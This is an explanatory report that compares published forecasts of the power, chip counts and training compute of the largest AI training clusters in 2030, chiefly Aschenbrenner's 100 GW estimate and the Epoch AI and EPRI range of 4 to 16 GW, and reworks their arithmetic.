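# Forecasts of AI Training Clusters and Training Runs in 2030 Compared

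## What a forecast of AI computing can count

Companies train large AI models on clusters of specialized chips, and since 2024 several analysts have forecast how large the biggest clusters will be by about 2030. The analysts mostly measure size in gigawatts (GW) of electric power. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Forecasts of the power that the largest AI training efforts or clusters will draw in 2030 range from about 4 GW to about 100 GW. The low figure comes from *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that studies trends in AI, and EPRI, a nonprofit research organization for the electricity sector. They expect the largest single training efforts of 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 GW. The high figure comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* (June 2024), a chapter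 of *Situational Awareness*, his essay on the near future of AI. He estimated that 100 GW would take more than 20% of US electricity production. A separate Epoch AI study, which extrapolates from the growth of about 500 AI supercomputers, projects that the largest one in 2030 will need 9 GW.

These forecasts all estimate roughly the same thing, the size of the largest system for training one model, so the differences between them reflect real disagreement. Many other published figures measure something else. In a summary of its work with EPRI, Epoch AI calls more than 100 GW plausible for all the world's AI data centers in 2030, whatever they are used for, while Aschenbrenner forecasts that much for a single cluster. A reader who sees "100 GW by 2030" in a headline has to check whether it refers to one cluster or to all AI data centers.

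### Runs, clusters, sites and fleets

A training run is the computation that produces one model, and it takes months. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained its model Grok 3 on at least 100,000 H100s, the leading Nvidia chip of its generation, at a data center in Memphis, Tennessee. EPRI estimates that the run used roughly 4e26 arithmetic operations (a 4 followed by 26 zeros) and may have lasted around 120 days. Because a run has a start and an end, forecasters can describe it by its total computation, its length or the power it draws.

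A training cluster is the set of chips that work together on such a run. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, describes clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of chips on one network that act as a single supercomputer. Owners spend billions on a cluster and will not leave it idle, so after the run they use it for other training or for inference, which is answering users' requests. Most clusters are in one place, though Google has already trained models across several data centers at once.

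A data center site is a location with buildings, a grid connection and a power rating. EPRI points out that a company may build a site larger than any one training run needs, to keep the option of larger runs. Amazon plans a campus of about 2 GW in Indiana for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The campus could reportedly carry one enormous run, but Amazon may fill it with smaller jobs if runs of that size prove unnecessary. Site figures also depend on which stage of construction they describe. EPRI's August 2025 list puts Meta's Louisiana campus at 1.5 GW by the end of 2027, 2 GW by 2030, and 5 GW at no stated date.

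A fleet is all the AI chips that one company uses, wherever they are and whoever owns them, so chips that Google rents to Anthropic belong to Anthropic's fleet. OpenAI disclosed a fleet of about 1.9 GW for the end of 2025, mostly in data centers that belong to Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that this fleet has the computing power of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Some chips are hard to assign to one company. Epoch AI leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, and counting them could raise OpenAI's total by as much as about a quarter.

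Only part of a company's computing fleet works on its largest training run. According to one press report that EPRI cites, OpenAI's projected computing bill for 2024 was $3 billion for training, $2 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. Aschenbrenner noted in Situational Awareness that of the 350,000 H100s Meta was buying, only about 45,000 were in its largest training clusters. Using the full purchase to estimate the size of those clusters would overstate it almost eightfold.

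A forecast can also count the total for a country or the world, which is a level above the fleet. One document can give very different but consistent figures for the same year because each counts something different. For 2028, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) forecasts 5 GW for the data center behind one training run, 20 to 25 GW for all frontier training in the United States, and at least 50 GW for the whole American AI sector. Frontier models are the largest and most capable ones at a given time.

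### Units of computation

Training a model takes a very large number of simple arithmetic operations on floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation. Each one is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. The common spelling "FLOPS" makes the two easy to confuse.

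A chip's speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. A 16-bit format keeps more digits than an 8-bit format, much as 3.142 keeps more than 3.1. At 8 bits the chip moves and multiplies half as much data per operation, so it does about twice as many operations per second. An H100 therefore has two advertised speeds, about 1e15 FLOP/s at 16 bits and 1.979e15 at 8 bits. Most recent models used 16-bit training, but Nvidia and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have already trained models at least partly in 8 bits.

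The choice of precision also affects the totals. Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) gives one projected run as 2e28 FLOP, or 4e28 FLOP at 8-bit precision. Both figures assume the same chips and time, so comparing the second with another forecast's 16-bit figure would show a twofold difference that comes only from the number format. On real workloads, the gain may also be less than double. EPRI cautions that lower precision could make training worse or reduce chip utilization.

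Chips differ in speed, so forecasters convert them all into one standard chip. An H100-equivalent, or H100e, is the computing speed of one H100, about 1e15 FLOP/s at 16 bits. A chip two and a half times as fast counts as 2.5 H100e. Epoch AI converts from 8-bit speeds. Dean uses total processing performance, a measure used in US export controls, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and about 990 trillion at 16 bits, and both give a total processing performance of about 15,800. The two methods give the same H100e count for any chip that, like the H100, is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. A count in H100e is therefore safer to compare across forecasts than a total in FLOP.

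### Units of power

A data center's power can be stated as critical IT power or facility power. Critical IT power is the most that the chips, servers and network equipment can draw. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses, and it is what the site needs from the grid or its own generators. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of total energy to computing energy. EPRI gives a PUE of 1.1 to 1.3 for modern AI data centers, so a site with 1 GW of critical IT power needs 1.1 to 1.3 GW of facility power.

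Each industry quotes the power figure it uses in its own business. Data center operators rent out space by the kilowatt of IT equipment, according to SemiAnalysis, which classifies sites the same way. EPRI, writing for utilities, uses facility power. Companies often don't specify which figure they mean. Epoch AI had to guess what OpenAI meant by 1.9 GW, and put 90% on critical IT power, partly because the other reading would have left OpenAI with surprisingly few chips, just over 1 million H100e.

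Both figures refer to a peak. A data center with a capacity of 100 MW (a tenth of a gigawatt) will likely use less energy over a year than it would if it drew 100 MW around the clock.

### Two formulas and an example

Most of the arithmetic in these forecasts comes down to two products:

**training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilization × time**

**power = number of chips × power per chip, including overhead**

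Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and EPRI reports that large runs typically reach 30 to 40%.

At 1e15 FLOP/s each, 100,000 H100s have a combined theoretical speed of 1e20 FLOP/s. At 35% utilization they achieve 3.5e19 FLOP/s, which over 100 days (8.64 million seconds) comes to 3.0e26 FLOP.

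A cluster needs more power than its chips are rated for. An H100 is rated at 700 W, but a standard server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip, and the other equipment in a large cluster raises this to around 1,500 W. So 100,000 chips need 150 MW, which agrees with the peak capacity of xAI's Memphis data center when it held that many. This figure may be a little low, because the IT equipment alone takes about 1,450 W per H100 in Epoch AI's later model. With a PUE of 1.1 to 1.3, the same cluster would need 160 to 190 MW.

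The calculated amount of computation is close to other estimates for clusters of this size. Dean estimates that 100,000 H100s would perform about 3e26 FLOP in four months, a longer run, at an assumed utilization of 30%. With a 120-day run and EPRI's figure of 4e26 FLOP for Grok 3, the first formula gives a utilization of 39%, which is within the usual range. This is a weak check because the estimate of Grok 3's total was probably based on much the same inputs.

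Only the first formula includes time and utilization. A developer who trains for 200 days needs only 50,000 chips and 75 MW for the same 3e26 FLOP. Better utilization also yields more computation with little or no change in peak power. Newer chips do more computation per unit of energy, which is known as hardware efficiency. In Epoch AI's model, a chip from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation counts as 2.53 H100e and needs about 2,090 W of IT power. About 40,000 of them match the 100,000 H100s while using 83 MW of IT power instead of 145 MW. This is why the power of the largest runs has grown more slowly than their computation.

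Converting gigawatts into FLOP requires assumptions about the chip, its utilization and the length of the run. Under the example's assumptions, 1 GW of H100s yields about 2e27 FLOP in 100 days, while 1 GW of Blackwell chips would yield well over 3e27.

### The five forecasts

Most of the public discussion concerns five forecasts from 2024 and 2025. Aschenbrenner's forecast and the joint one by Epoch AI and EPRI are at opposite ends of the range. Dean wrote his as a technical supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over much of AI research within a few years. Anthropic published its forecast in a policy paper that urges the US government to speed up permits for data centers and power lines. SemiAnalysis sells its models by subscription, publishes parts of them in its newsletter, and revises them as construction proceeds.

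| Author | Date | Quantity counted | Last year covered | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | March 2024, with later updates | Power capacity of individual data centers, and their total | 2032 | Satellite images, chip shipments, facility records |
| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness | June 2024 | Largest training cluster | 2030 | Past growth in training compute, carried forward in round numbers |
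| Dean, for *AI 2027* | April 2025 | World stock of AI chips, the leading company's fleet, its training runs | 2027 | Model of chip production and of who gets the chips |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | Data center needed for one training run | 2028 | A developer's own projection |
| Epoch AI and EPRI | August 2025 | Facility power of the largest training run | 2030 | Measured growth rates of past runs |

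Dean's forecast ends in December 2027 and Anthropic's in 2028, so any 2030 figure attributed to either is someone else's extrapolation. The SemiAnalysis model gives quarterly figures to 2032 and tracks more than 5,000 facilities. But the firm's product page lists forecasts of chip shipments only through 2027, and the figures for later years presumably rely on construction plans, which companies can still change.

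## A rough trend carried forward in Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner's method is the simplest of the five. In Situational Awareness he starts with the cluster OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023, and multiplies the cluster's size by ten every two years until 2030. The essay argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the work of human experts, is plausible by 2027, and the cluster forecast estimates the money, electricity and chips needed for the race toward it.

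| Year | Growth since GPT-4 | H100e | Cost | Power | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-4 cluster | ~10,000 | ~$500 million | ~10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| ~2024 | 10x | ~100,000 | billions | ~100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| ~2026 | 100x | ~1 million | tens of billions | ~1 GW | Hoover Dam or a large nuclear reactor |
| ~2028 | 1,000x | ~10 million | hundreds of billions | ~10 GW | a small or medium US state |
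| ~2030 | 10,000x | ~100 million | $1 trillion or more | ~100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

Situational Awareness calls its table a rough back-of-the-envelope calculation, and some entries give only an order of magnitude. The figures for 2030 depend on a growth rate, a price trend and a fixed amount of power per H100e.

### From GPT-4 to 100 million H100s

OpenAI never published the size of the GPT-4 cluster. Aschenbrenner relied on outside estimates of about 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip before the H100, and counted an H100 as two to three times as fast, which gives roughly 10,000 H100e. SemiAnalysis puts the cluster at 20,000 A100s with a combined 6.28e18 FLOP/s at 16 bits, or about 6,300 H100e. At the same speed per chip, 25,000 A100s would equal about 7,900 H100e. Rounding the starting point up to 10,000 therefore inflates every later row by 30 to 60%, which is small next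 to the other uncertainties.

Aschenbrenner uses a growth rate of half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, which is a factor of about 3.2 each year or ten every two years. He took the rate from Epoch AI's data on training compute, as explained in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, an earlier chapter of Situational Awareness. Training compute had recently grown much faster than that, from about 4e21 FLOP for GPT-2 in 2019 to between 8e24 and 4e25 for GPT-4. Aschenbrenner treated part of that increase as a one-time gain, because the developers of GPT-3 could move from a small experiment to a whole data center that already existed, while GPT-4 and its successors each needed a new cluster. He therefore used the slower rate of the previous decade and a half, which over eight years gives 10,000 times the GPT-4 cluster.

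In its cost column, Situational Awareness puts GPT-4's cluster at $500 million because the commonly cited $100 million covers only about three months' rent on the chips. A company that wants one of the largest clusters in the world has to pay for building it, and also needs it for experiments, failed runs and other models. The paper reaches $500 million in two ways. Renting 25,000 A100s at $1 an hour for two to three years costs about that much, and so does building a cluster with 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each, if the chips make up half the cost.

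At $50,000 each, 100 million H100e would cost $5 trillion. Aschenbrenner lowers this to $1 trillion by assuming that computation per dollar improves by about 35% a year. That rate would reduce the cost to $0.45 trillion over the eight years from 2022, or to about $0.8 trillion over the six years from 2024. The later start fits his reasoning better, since he had already priced the GPT-4 cluster in H100s and thought the move from A100s to H100s had brought little gain per dollar. The 35% is also higher than his own evidence supports. He cites Epoch AI data that show less than a tenfold gain over a decade, at most 26% a year, and expects progress to slow. At 26% a year from 2024, the cluster would cost $1.3 trillion.

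His "$1T+" is a fair summary of that range. Chip prices have since moved in the cheaper direction. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a newer Epoch AI estimate of 49% a year since 2023. That estimate covers only the chips, though, and Aschenbrenner expected the rest of the data center to become more expensive as companies had to build new power plants.

His power estimates were cruder. SemiAnalysis had estimated about 1,400 W per H100, including cooling, networking and storage, and he rounded this down to 1 kW per H100e for every year from 2022 to 2030. He expected some gains in computation per watt, but thought they would be limited once chipmakers had exhausted the gains from specialization and low precision. The 1 kW figure fits the chips of 2025 well. In Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a 10 GW site holds about 3.7 million Blackwell chips.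 At 2.53 H100e each, they come to 9.4 million H100e, close to his figure for 2028. But a cluster that opens in 2030 would use newer chips, and if hardware efficiency keeps improving, 100 million H100e would need far less than 100 GW.

### Cluster growth and longer runs

Aschenbrenner applied the growth rate of training compute, half an OOM a year, to the size of clusters. The two would grow at the same rate only if training runs always lasted equally long and used their chips equally well, but runs have been getting longer. Heffernan reports that Epoch AI attributes the growth in frontier training compute since 2018 to each year's runs using 1.7 times as many chips, using chips 1.4 times as fast, and lasting 1.5 times as long. Only the number and speed of chips enlarge the cluster, and together they multiply its size by about 2.4 a year, instead of the 3.2 implied by half an OOM. Over eight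 years, the cluster would grow a thousandfold instead of ten thousandfold, reaching 10 million H100e in 2030, the number Aschenbrenner gives for 2028.

That correction goes too far if developers want training compute to keep growing as fast as before. Run lengths can't grow by half every year for long, because a three-month run in 2022 would become more than six years by 2030. Once runs stop getting longer, the cluster has to grow faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate. If runs doubled to about half a year and stayed there, the computation in Aschenbrenner's 2030 row would need 50 million H100e instead of 100 million.

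Aschenbrenner also chose a low growth rate for training compute, 3.2 times a year. Epoch AI's study of AI supercomputers gives 4.1 times a year since 2010, which would multiply GPT-4's training compute by about 80,000 over eight years. His rate is still higher than the growth rate of the clusters themselves, so the forecast is conservative about the compute used to train the largest model of 2030 and aggressive about the hardware. It can be roughly right about one and wrong about the other.

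### What a trillion dollars would buy

The cost and power columns don't fit together well. In the 2022 row, $500 million buys 10 MW, or $50 billion per gigawatt. In the 2030 row, $1 trillion buys 100 GW, or $10 billion per gigawatt. The cost per gigawatt falls to a fifth because computation becomes cheaper in Aschenbrenner's figures but not more power-efficient. In practice, a new generation of chips usually improves both cost and power efficiency, so a dollar buys more computation without a proportional increase in power.

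A calculation that circulated in forum discussions of the essay starts from cost instead. A cluster of 100,000 H100s cost about $4 billion and drew 150 MW. At the same ratio, $1 trillion would buy 37 GW, or about seven sites of 5 GW each. Developers would have to be able to train one model across all of them. With chips 30% more efficient than the Blackwell B200, a system of about 35 GW could perform 3e29 FLOP in a few months, roughly 15,000 times the 2e25 FLOP rumored for GPT-4. This matches the growth that Aschenbrenner forecast, with about a third of the power he expected.

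The forum calculation also gives Aschenbrenner's date. It goes from 150 MW to a trillion-dollar system in three steps (1 GW, 5 GW and 35 GW), and at 18 to 24 months per step, it reaches the last in 2029 or 2030. Its writer still considered 100 GW reasonable for the scenario because other data centers would serve users and more than one company would be building. But Aschenbrenner's 100 GW is for a single training cluster, and his total for all AI is several times larger.

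The result depends on the price per gigawatt, which the calculation holds at its 2024 level. In a later forum estimate, a 5 GW system costs about $200 billion, with $140 billion for computing hardware and the rest for buildings, power and cooling. That is $40 billion per gigawatt, so $1 trillion would buy 25 GW. Aschenbrenner gave a lower price when he discussed the essay with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (June 2024). He said a 10 GW cluster would cost "a couple of hundred billion", or about $20 billion per gigawatt, so $1 trillion would buy 50 GW. At these prices, a 100 GW cluster would cost $2 trillion to $4 trillion.

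Situational Awareness partly addresses the point about efficiency. It says that if chips unexpectedly became much more efficient, companies would probably use the same power to get more computation. That could happen, but the trillion dollars in the table would not cover the additional chips.

### Total investment in AI

Aschenbrenner made a second table for worldwide investment in AI. He guessed that it would double every year, growing more slowly than the largest cluster.

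| Year | Annual investment | AI chips shipped (H100e) | Power, as share of US electricity production | Share of TSMC's current leading-edge output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ~$150 billion | ~5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| ~2026 | ~$500 billion | tens of millions | 5% | ~25% |
| ~2028 | ~$2 trillion | ~100 million | 20% | ~100% |
| ~2030 | ~$8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 100% | 4 times current capacity |

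TSMC is the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. The power column compares demand with US electricity production only for scale, since some of the data centers would be abroad. To support this trajectory, Situational Awareness cites a forecast by AMD, Nvidia's main rival, that the market for AI chips will reach $400 billion by 2027. It estimates that this implies more than $700 billion of total AI spending.

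In the two tables, the largest cluster grows faster than the world's chip shipments, so its share of them rises. In 2024 its 100,000 H100e equal 1 or 2% of a year's shipments. In 2030 its 100 million would equal a quarter, if "many hundreds of millions" means 400 million. At its 2024 share, it would have only 4 to 8 million. Aschenbrenner explains the rise in a footnote, where he expects the industry to consolidate to a few leading developers. The 100 GW cluster thus requires both an enormous expansion of the industry and a company or consortium that can claim a large part of the industry's chips for one system.

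### Revenue, gas and chip factories

Most of the chapter argues that companies could pay for and supply such a buildout. The revenue argument begins with OpenAI, whose annualized revenue reportedly rose from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. If revenue kept doubling every six months, it would reach $10 billion by early 2025, and a large technology company could have $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. Situational Awareness supports the latter figure with a hypothetical in which a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million subscribers pay $100 a month for an AI add-on, which would bring in about $140 billion a year.

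When Patel objected that this was a lot for a third of Office subscribers, Aschenbrenner answered that the price equals the value of a few hours of an office worker's productivity a month. This shows that customers could afford AI, but not that they would adopt it so quickly. He concedes in a footnote that companies may need years to fit imperfect systems into their work. Beyond $100 billion, his argument depends on AGI. He reasons that because office workers worldwide earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, a system that could replace even a fraction of them would pay for the trillion-dollar cluster.

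The historical comparisons in Situational Awareness fit the nearer years of its investment table better than 2030. Aschenbrenner compares $1 trillion of AI investment a year, about 3% of US GDP, with earlier efforts. The Manhattan and Apollo programs peaked at 0.4% of GDP, and private investment in British railways from 1841 to 1850 totaled about 40% of one year's GDP. These examples make $1 trillion a year by 2027 look extreme but possible. The $8 trillion for 2030 would be more than a quarter of US GDP, though the spending would come from the whole world. His precedents on that scale are China's economy-wide investment, which has exceeded 40% of GDP for two decades, and borrowing in the Second World War, which exceeded 60% of GDP in the United States and 100% in Britain and Japan. He adds that $10 trillion a year could become plausible if AGI sped up growth.

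Aschenbrenner considered power the tightest supply limit on AI clusters. US electricity generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade, and a new nuclear plant takes about ten years to build. He proposed using natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania produce about 36 billion cubic feet a day, enough for just under 150 GW with simple generators or 250 GW with combined-cycle plants, which also use the waste heat. He estimated that a 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in less than a year.

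The well count is too low by his own figures. At 0.01 billion cubic feet a day per well, 1,200 wells yield 12 billion cubic feet a day, but 100 GW requires about 14 billion with combined-cycle plants and 24 billion with simple generators. That would take 1,400 to 2,400 wells, or 12 to 20 months of drilling with the same rigs. This is still quick, and gas supply does not look like the obstacle.

Aschenbrenner says that turning the gas into electricity is harder. He estimates that 100 GW of gas plants would cost about $100 billion and that a combined-cycle plant takes about two years to build, but he doesn't estimate how many turbines manufacturers can make in a year. Companies have since moved in the direction he recommended. *Mapping the Shadow Grid* (Haider and Burch, 2026) counts 56 GW of announced power plants that will supply data centers directly, without going through the public grid.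 Those plants are for many data centers and many owners, and together they would power little more than half of his one cluster.

Aschenbrenner blamed the remaining delays on policy, namely slow permits, regulation of utilities and power lines, and technology companies' climate commitments. He says little about workers. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (October 2025), the 1.2 GW data center that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abilene, Texas, employs over 5,000 people. At the same ratio, 100 GW would take 417,000 workers, in a country with 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers. Experience would lower that number, and higher wages would draw people from other construction.

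Situational Awareness is more convincing on chips. TSMC could make about 3 million wafers a year on its two most advanced production lines, with each wafer yielding about 35 H100s. The 100 million chips of the 2030 cluster would need 2.9 million wafers, nearly a full year of that output. To supply the whole industry by 2030 as well, TSMC would have to build "dozens" of new factories at about $20 billion each. Situational Awareness may overestimate the number of factories. Four times the capacity it assumes is 1.6 million wafers a month, which would take 16 factories making 100,000 a month each, even if no existing factories switch to AI.

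He expected shortages sooner in two more specialized products, the packaging that joins chips to their memory and the high-bandwidth memory itself, but thought manufacturers could expand production of both fairly easily. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* independently arrives at a chip count close to his. It estimates that manufacturers could probably supply 100 million H100e for a single training run by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million, after setting aside chips for other companies and for serving users. The estimate covers only manufacturing capacity, not whether anyone would buy that many chips for one cluster or find the power for them.

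### Caveats and later statements

Aschenbrenner was more confident about the early rows than about the last one. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he called a hundredfold increase over GPT-4 very likely by the end of 2027, about a year later than in the table. He called a cluster providing close to a thousandfold increase only plausible by then. He also wrote that a trillion-dollar cluster might deliver three times more computation than the table shows, and that power would be much easier to find if developers could spread a training run over a hundred places.

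Aschenbrenner's case for AGI doesn't depend on the 100 GW cluster he forecast for 2030, so a reader can reject that forecast and still accept most of the essay. He thought it "pretty likely" that a cluster costing about $100 billion or less would be enough, and told Patel that his best guess was that AGI would take around 10 GW. The trillion-dollar cluster would then train systems beyond human ability, or serve as a fallback if AGI proved harder than he expected.

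He also stood to gain if investors believed in the buildout. When the essay came out, he was starting an investment firm, and he wrote in the closing note that the forecast was not yet "fully priced in" to the shares of Nvidia and TSMC. The resulting hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, bought shares in chip, infrastructure and power companies, and by 2025 it managed over $1.5 billion, according to Fortune (2026). His calculations are public and anyone can redo them, but the incentive is a reason for caution where he had to choose between a high and a low assumption, as with power per chip.

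He does not appear to have published a revised cluster table or a reply to the cost calculation. His later forecasts concern revenue. In November 2026, after his fund had lost 67% of its value from its June peak, he sent investors a 167-page letter projecting combined revenue of more than $1 trillion for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2027, as Mint's *From Nvidia to gold* reports. According to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*, he thinks Anthropic alone could reach an annualized $1.2 trillion by the end of that year, fifteen times its current rate, or $420 billion under heavy restrictions on AI. Revenue on that scale would make a trillion-dollar cluster affordable. Anthropic is among the fund's largest investments.

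## Measured growth rates in the Epoch AI and EPRI study

Aschenbrenner's forecast uses one rounded growth rate, whereas EPRI and Epoch AI, in their August 2025 study, measured the growth of training compute, hardware efficiency and run length separately. From these rates they calculated how fast the power of the largest training run will grow. Their central estimate is 2.6-fold a year, and the range of 2.2 to 2.9 gives their forecast of 4 to 16 GW in 2030. Epoch AI did the analysis under contract to EPRI.

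### The formula and its inputs

A run's training compute equals the power of its cluster, multiplied by the computation the cluster gets from each unit of energy and by the length of the run. Power is therefore compute divided by efficiency and run length, and the same relation holds for their growth rates:

**growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in hardware efficiency)**

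In EPRI's worked example, training compute quadruples each year, runs get 26% longer and chips become 40% more efficient. Power therefore grows 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27 times a year, close to the 2.2 times a year that Epoch AI measured from the hardware behind the largest models since 2018. However, the example combines compute growth that fits frontier models with growth in run length from a much wider group of models. Frontier training runs have been getting about 50% longer each year. With that figure and compute growth of 4.2 times a year, the formula gives power growth of 2.0 times a year.

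| Factor | Measured growth a year | Growth a year assumed to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2x since 2018 | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) |
| Hardware efficiency | 26% to 40% | 33% to 52% |
| Run length | 26% to 50% | 10% to 20% |
| Power of the largest run | 2.2x since 2018 | 2.6x (2.2x to 2.9x) |

The forecast for power is higher than the historical rate mainly because it expects run lengths to grow more slowly than before.

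### Training compute

The growth rate of 4.2 times a year comes from a 2024 analysis by Sevilla and Roldán of models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. Growth was faster before 2018, at 6.7 times a year. The 90% interval for the 4.2 estimate is 3.6 to 4.9. It covers only the uncertainty in measuring past growth, and EPRI calls the extrapolation to 2030 a simplification.

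Cost is the main reason to expect a slowdown. The cost of training frontier models has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and xAI's Memphis cluster cost an estimated $7 billion. After a few more years at that pace, a single cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and investors will pay for it only if larger models keep bringing in more revenue.

Better algorithms are a weaker reason to expect smaller training runs. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance had already been falling by about two thirds every year for a decade when DeepSeek matched Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the compute. Developers had used those earlier savings to train better models. Some observers expected training runs to shrink after DeepSeek's result, but the large American cloud companies all raised their AI spending after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

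Reasoning models improve by working longer on each answer, so developers could spend more on inference and less on training. EPRI and Epoch AI think that training will keep pace because reasoning models also get better with more training compute, and a better-trained model needs less computation per answer. A simplified Epoch AI model of this trade-off suggests that developers should spend roughly equal amounts on each. That supports continued growth in training as long as total spending grows, but it doesn't establish 4.2 as the rate.

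Epoch AI and EPRI also accept that growth this fast "must slow down eventually, almost certainly by the 2030s", so the forecast depends on the slowdown coming after 2030.

### Hardware efficiency

Hobbhahn and colleagues found that chip efficiency improved by 26% a year across 47 chips from 2010 to 2023. In a sample of nine widely used AI chips, it improved by 40% a year, with an interval from 30% to 60%. The larger sample gives a more reliable average, but the smaller one is closer to what AI companies buy. EPRI and Epoch AI use the midpoint of the two rates, 33%, as their low case.

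The evidence from recent chips on how fast efficiency is improving is mixed. Nvidia's B200 is 62% more efficient than the H100, released two years earlier, which is a gain of 27% a year. Google's sixth-generation AI chip is 67% more efficient than its predecessor, released just over a year earlier.

The high case, 52% a year, also assumes a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training. If this doubles the computation per watt over five years, it adds about 15% a year to the 33%. Part of this gain comes only from the unit of measurement, because Epoch AI's database counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally.

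The forecast leaves out several other possible gains. It holds constant the power that servers and buildings need beyond the chips, which is reasonable for the buildings because the best ones already waste little. It also holds utilization constant because past data show no clear trend. If utilization rose from 35% to 50%, the same run would need 30% less power, but larger clusters make it harder to keep every chip busy.

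Physical limits on processor efficiency are unlikely to matter by 2030. A 2023 study estimated that today's type of processor could still become 50 to 1,000 times more efficient. Even a 50-fold gain would take about ten years at 50% a year.

### Run length

Many recent frontier runs lasted around 100 days. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days, and Falcon-180B's run, the longest disclosed among recent large models, took 180 days. If run length kept growing by 26% a year, it would rise from 100 days to 400 in six years.

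An earlier Epoch AI analysis concluded that no training run should last more than 14 or 15 months, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer who started later could finish at the same time with a better model. Companies also have reason to stop well before that limit, since rivals release new models every few months. EPRI and Epoch AI therefore assume that run length grows 10% to 20% a year. At 15%, runs would last about 200 days in 2030.

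This input has the least data behind it. The 10% and 20% figures are the analysts' judgment of how much an observed trend will change, whereas the other two inputs mostly continue past trends.

### From 80 MW to 16 GW

Epoch AI combined the inputs with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each growth rate from its range and applies the formula. The median result is growth of 2.6 times a year, and 80% of the results lie between 2.2 and 2.9.

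A simpler calculation that treats each input range as a 90% interval gives almost the same figures. Training compute accounts for about four fifths of the variance in that calculation, so the range of 4 to 16 GW mostly reflects how precisely Epoch AI could measure past growth in compute. The range doesn't account for a possible break in the trend.

Turning growth rates into gigawatts also requires a starting point. Epoch AI fitted a line to the training power of the five largest models at each point in time, where enough public information was available. It then raised the line to about the 80th percentile of the scatter to represent the largest run instead of a typical large one. The raised line reaches about 80 MW at the start of 2025. The study's main text rounds this to "around 100 MW", but the published ranges follow from 80 MW.

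| Power at the start of 2025 | Growth a year | Start of 2028 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 MW (fitted line) | 2.2x | 0.9 GW | 4.1 GW |
| 80 MW | 2.6x | 1.4 GW | 9.5 GW |
| 80 MW | 2.9x | 2.0 GW | 16.4 GW |
| 150 MW (Grok 3) | 2.2x | 1.6 GW | 7.7 GW |
| 150 MW | 2.6x | 2.6 GW | 17.8 GW |
| 150 MW | 2.9x | 3.7 GW | 30.8 GW |

The first three rows reproduce the published ranges of 1 to 2 GW for 2028 and 4 to 16 GW for 2030. The last three start from the 150 MW of Grok 3, the largest run at the time, so their figures are nearly twice as high.

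Epoch AI had a reason not to start its forecast from Grok 3, since a single record can be an outlier. On the fitted line, the largest run at the beginning of 2023 would draw about 17 MW, and GPT-4's cluster drew 22 MW. Grok 3 is much further above the line, perhaps because xAI built unusually fast. But the forecast is for the largest run, and its data lag because companies announce models months after they begin training them. The right starting point is probably somewhere between the two. The choice affects the forecast power more than the dates, because at a growth rate of 2.6 times a year, power rises from 80 to 150 MW in eight months.

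For the same reason, it matters which part of 2030 a forecast describes. The published figures fit the beginning of the year, and another year of growth would raise the range to between 9 and 48 GW by the end.

### Interactions between the factors

EPRI warns that the three factors are not independent. Training compute depends partly on run length, so when runs stop getting longer, a developer can either build a larger cluster to keep compute on its trend or accept slower growth. The 2.6 figure is based on the assumption that developers build larger clusters.

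For the second case, the study's "historic baseline" continues the past growth in power of 2.2 times a year. It assumes that companies will keep enlarging clusters as they have since 2018, whatever happens to run lengths, and gives the 4 GW at the bottom of the range. With the study's middle values for efficiency and run length, compute would then grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 4.2. After five years, the largest run would have a little less than half the compute it would have had on trend.

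Efficiency can also affect compute. If companies used better chips to train larger models on the same power, as Aschenbrenner expected, a breakthrough in efficiency would raise compute and leave power unchanged, contrary to the formula.

One reason to treat compute as the steady factor is that its growth has barely changed while the industry moved from image recognition to language models and from one generation of chips to the next. Technical limits may also keep growth steady, because a larger run needs a larger model, more data and many preliminary experiments, so a company with a sudden surplus of computing power can't use all of it at once. The formula is therefore a reasonable first estimate, but it is less suited to predicting the effect of a sharp change in one input.

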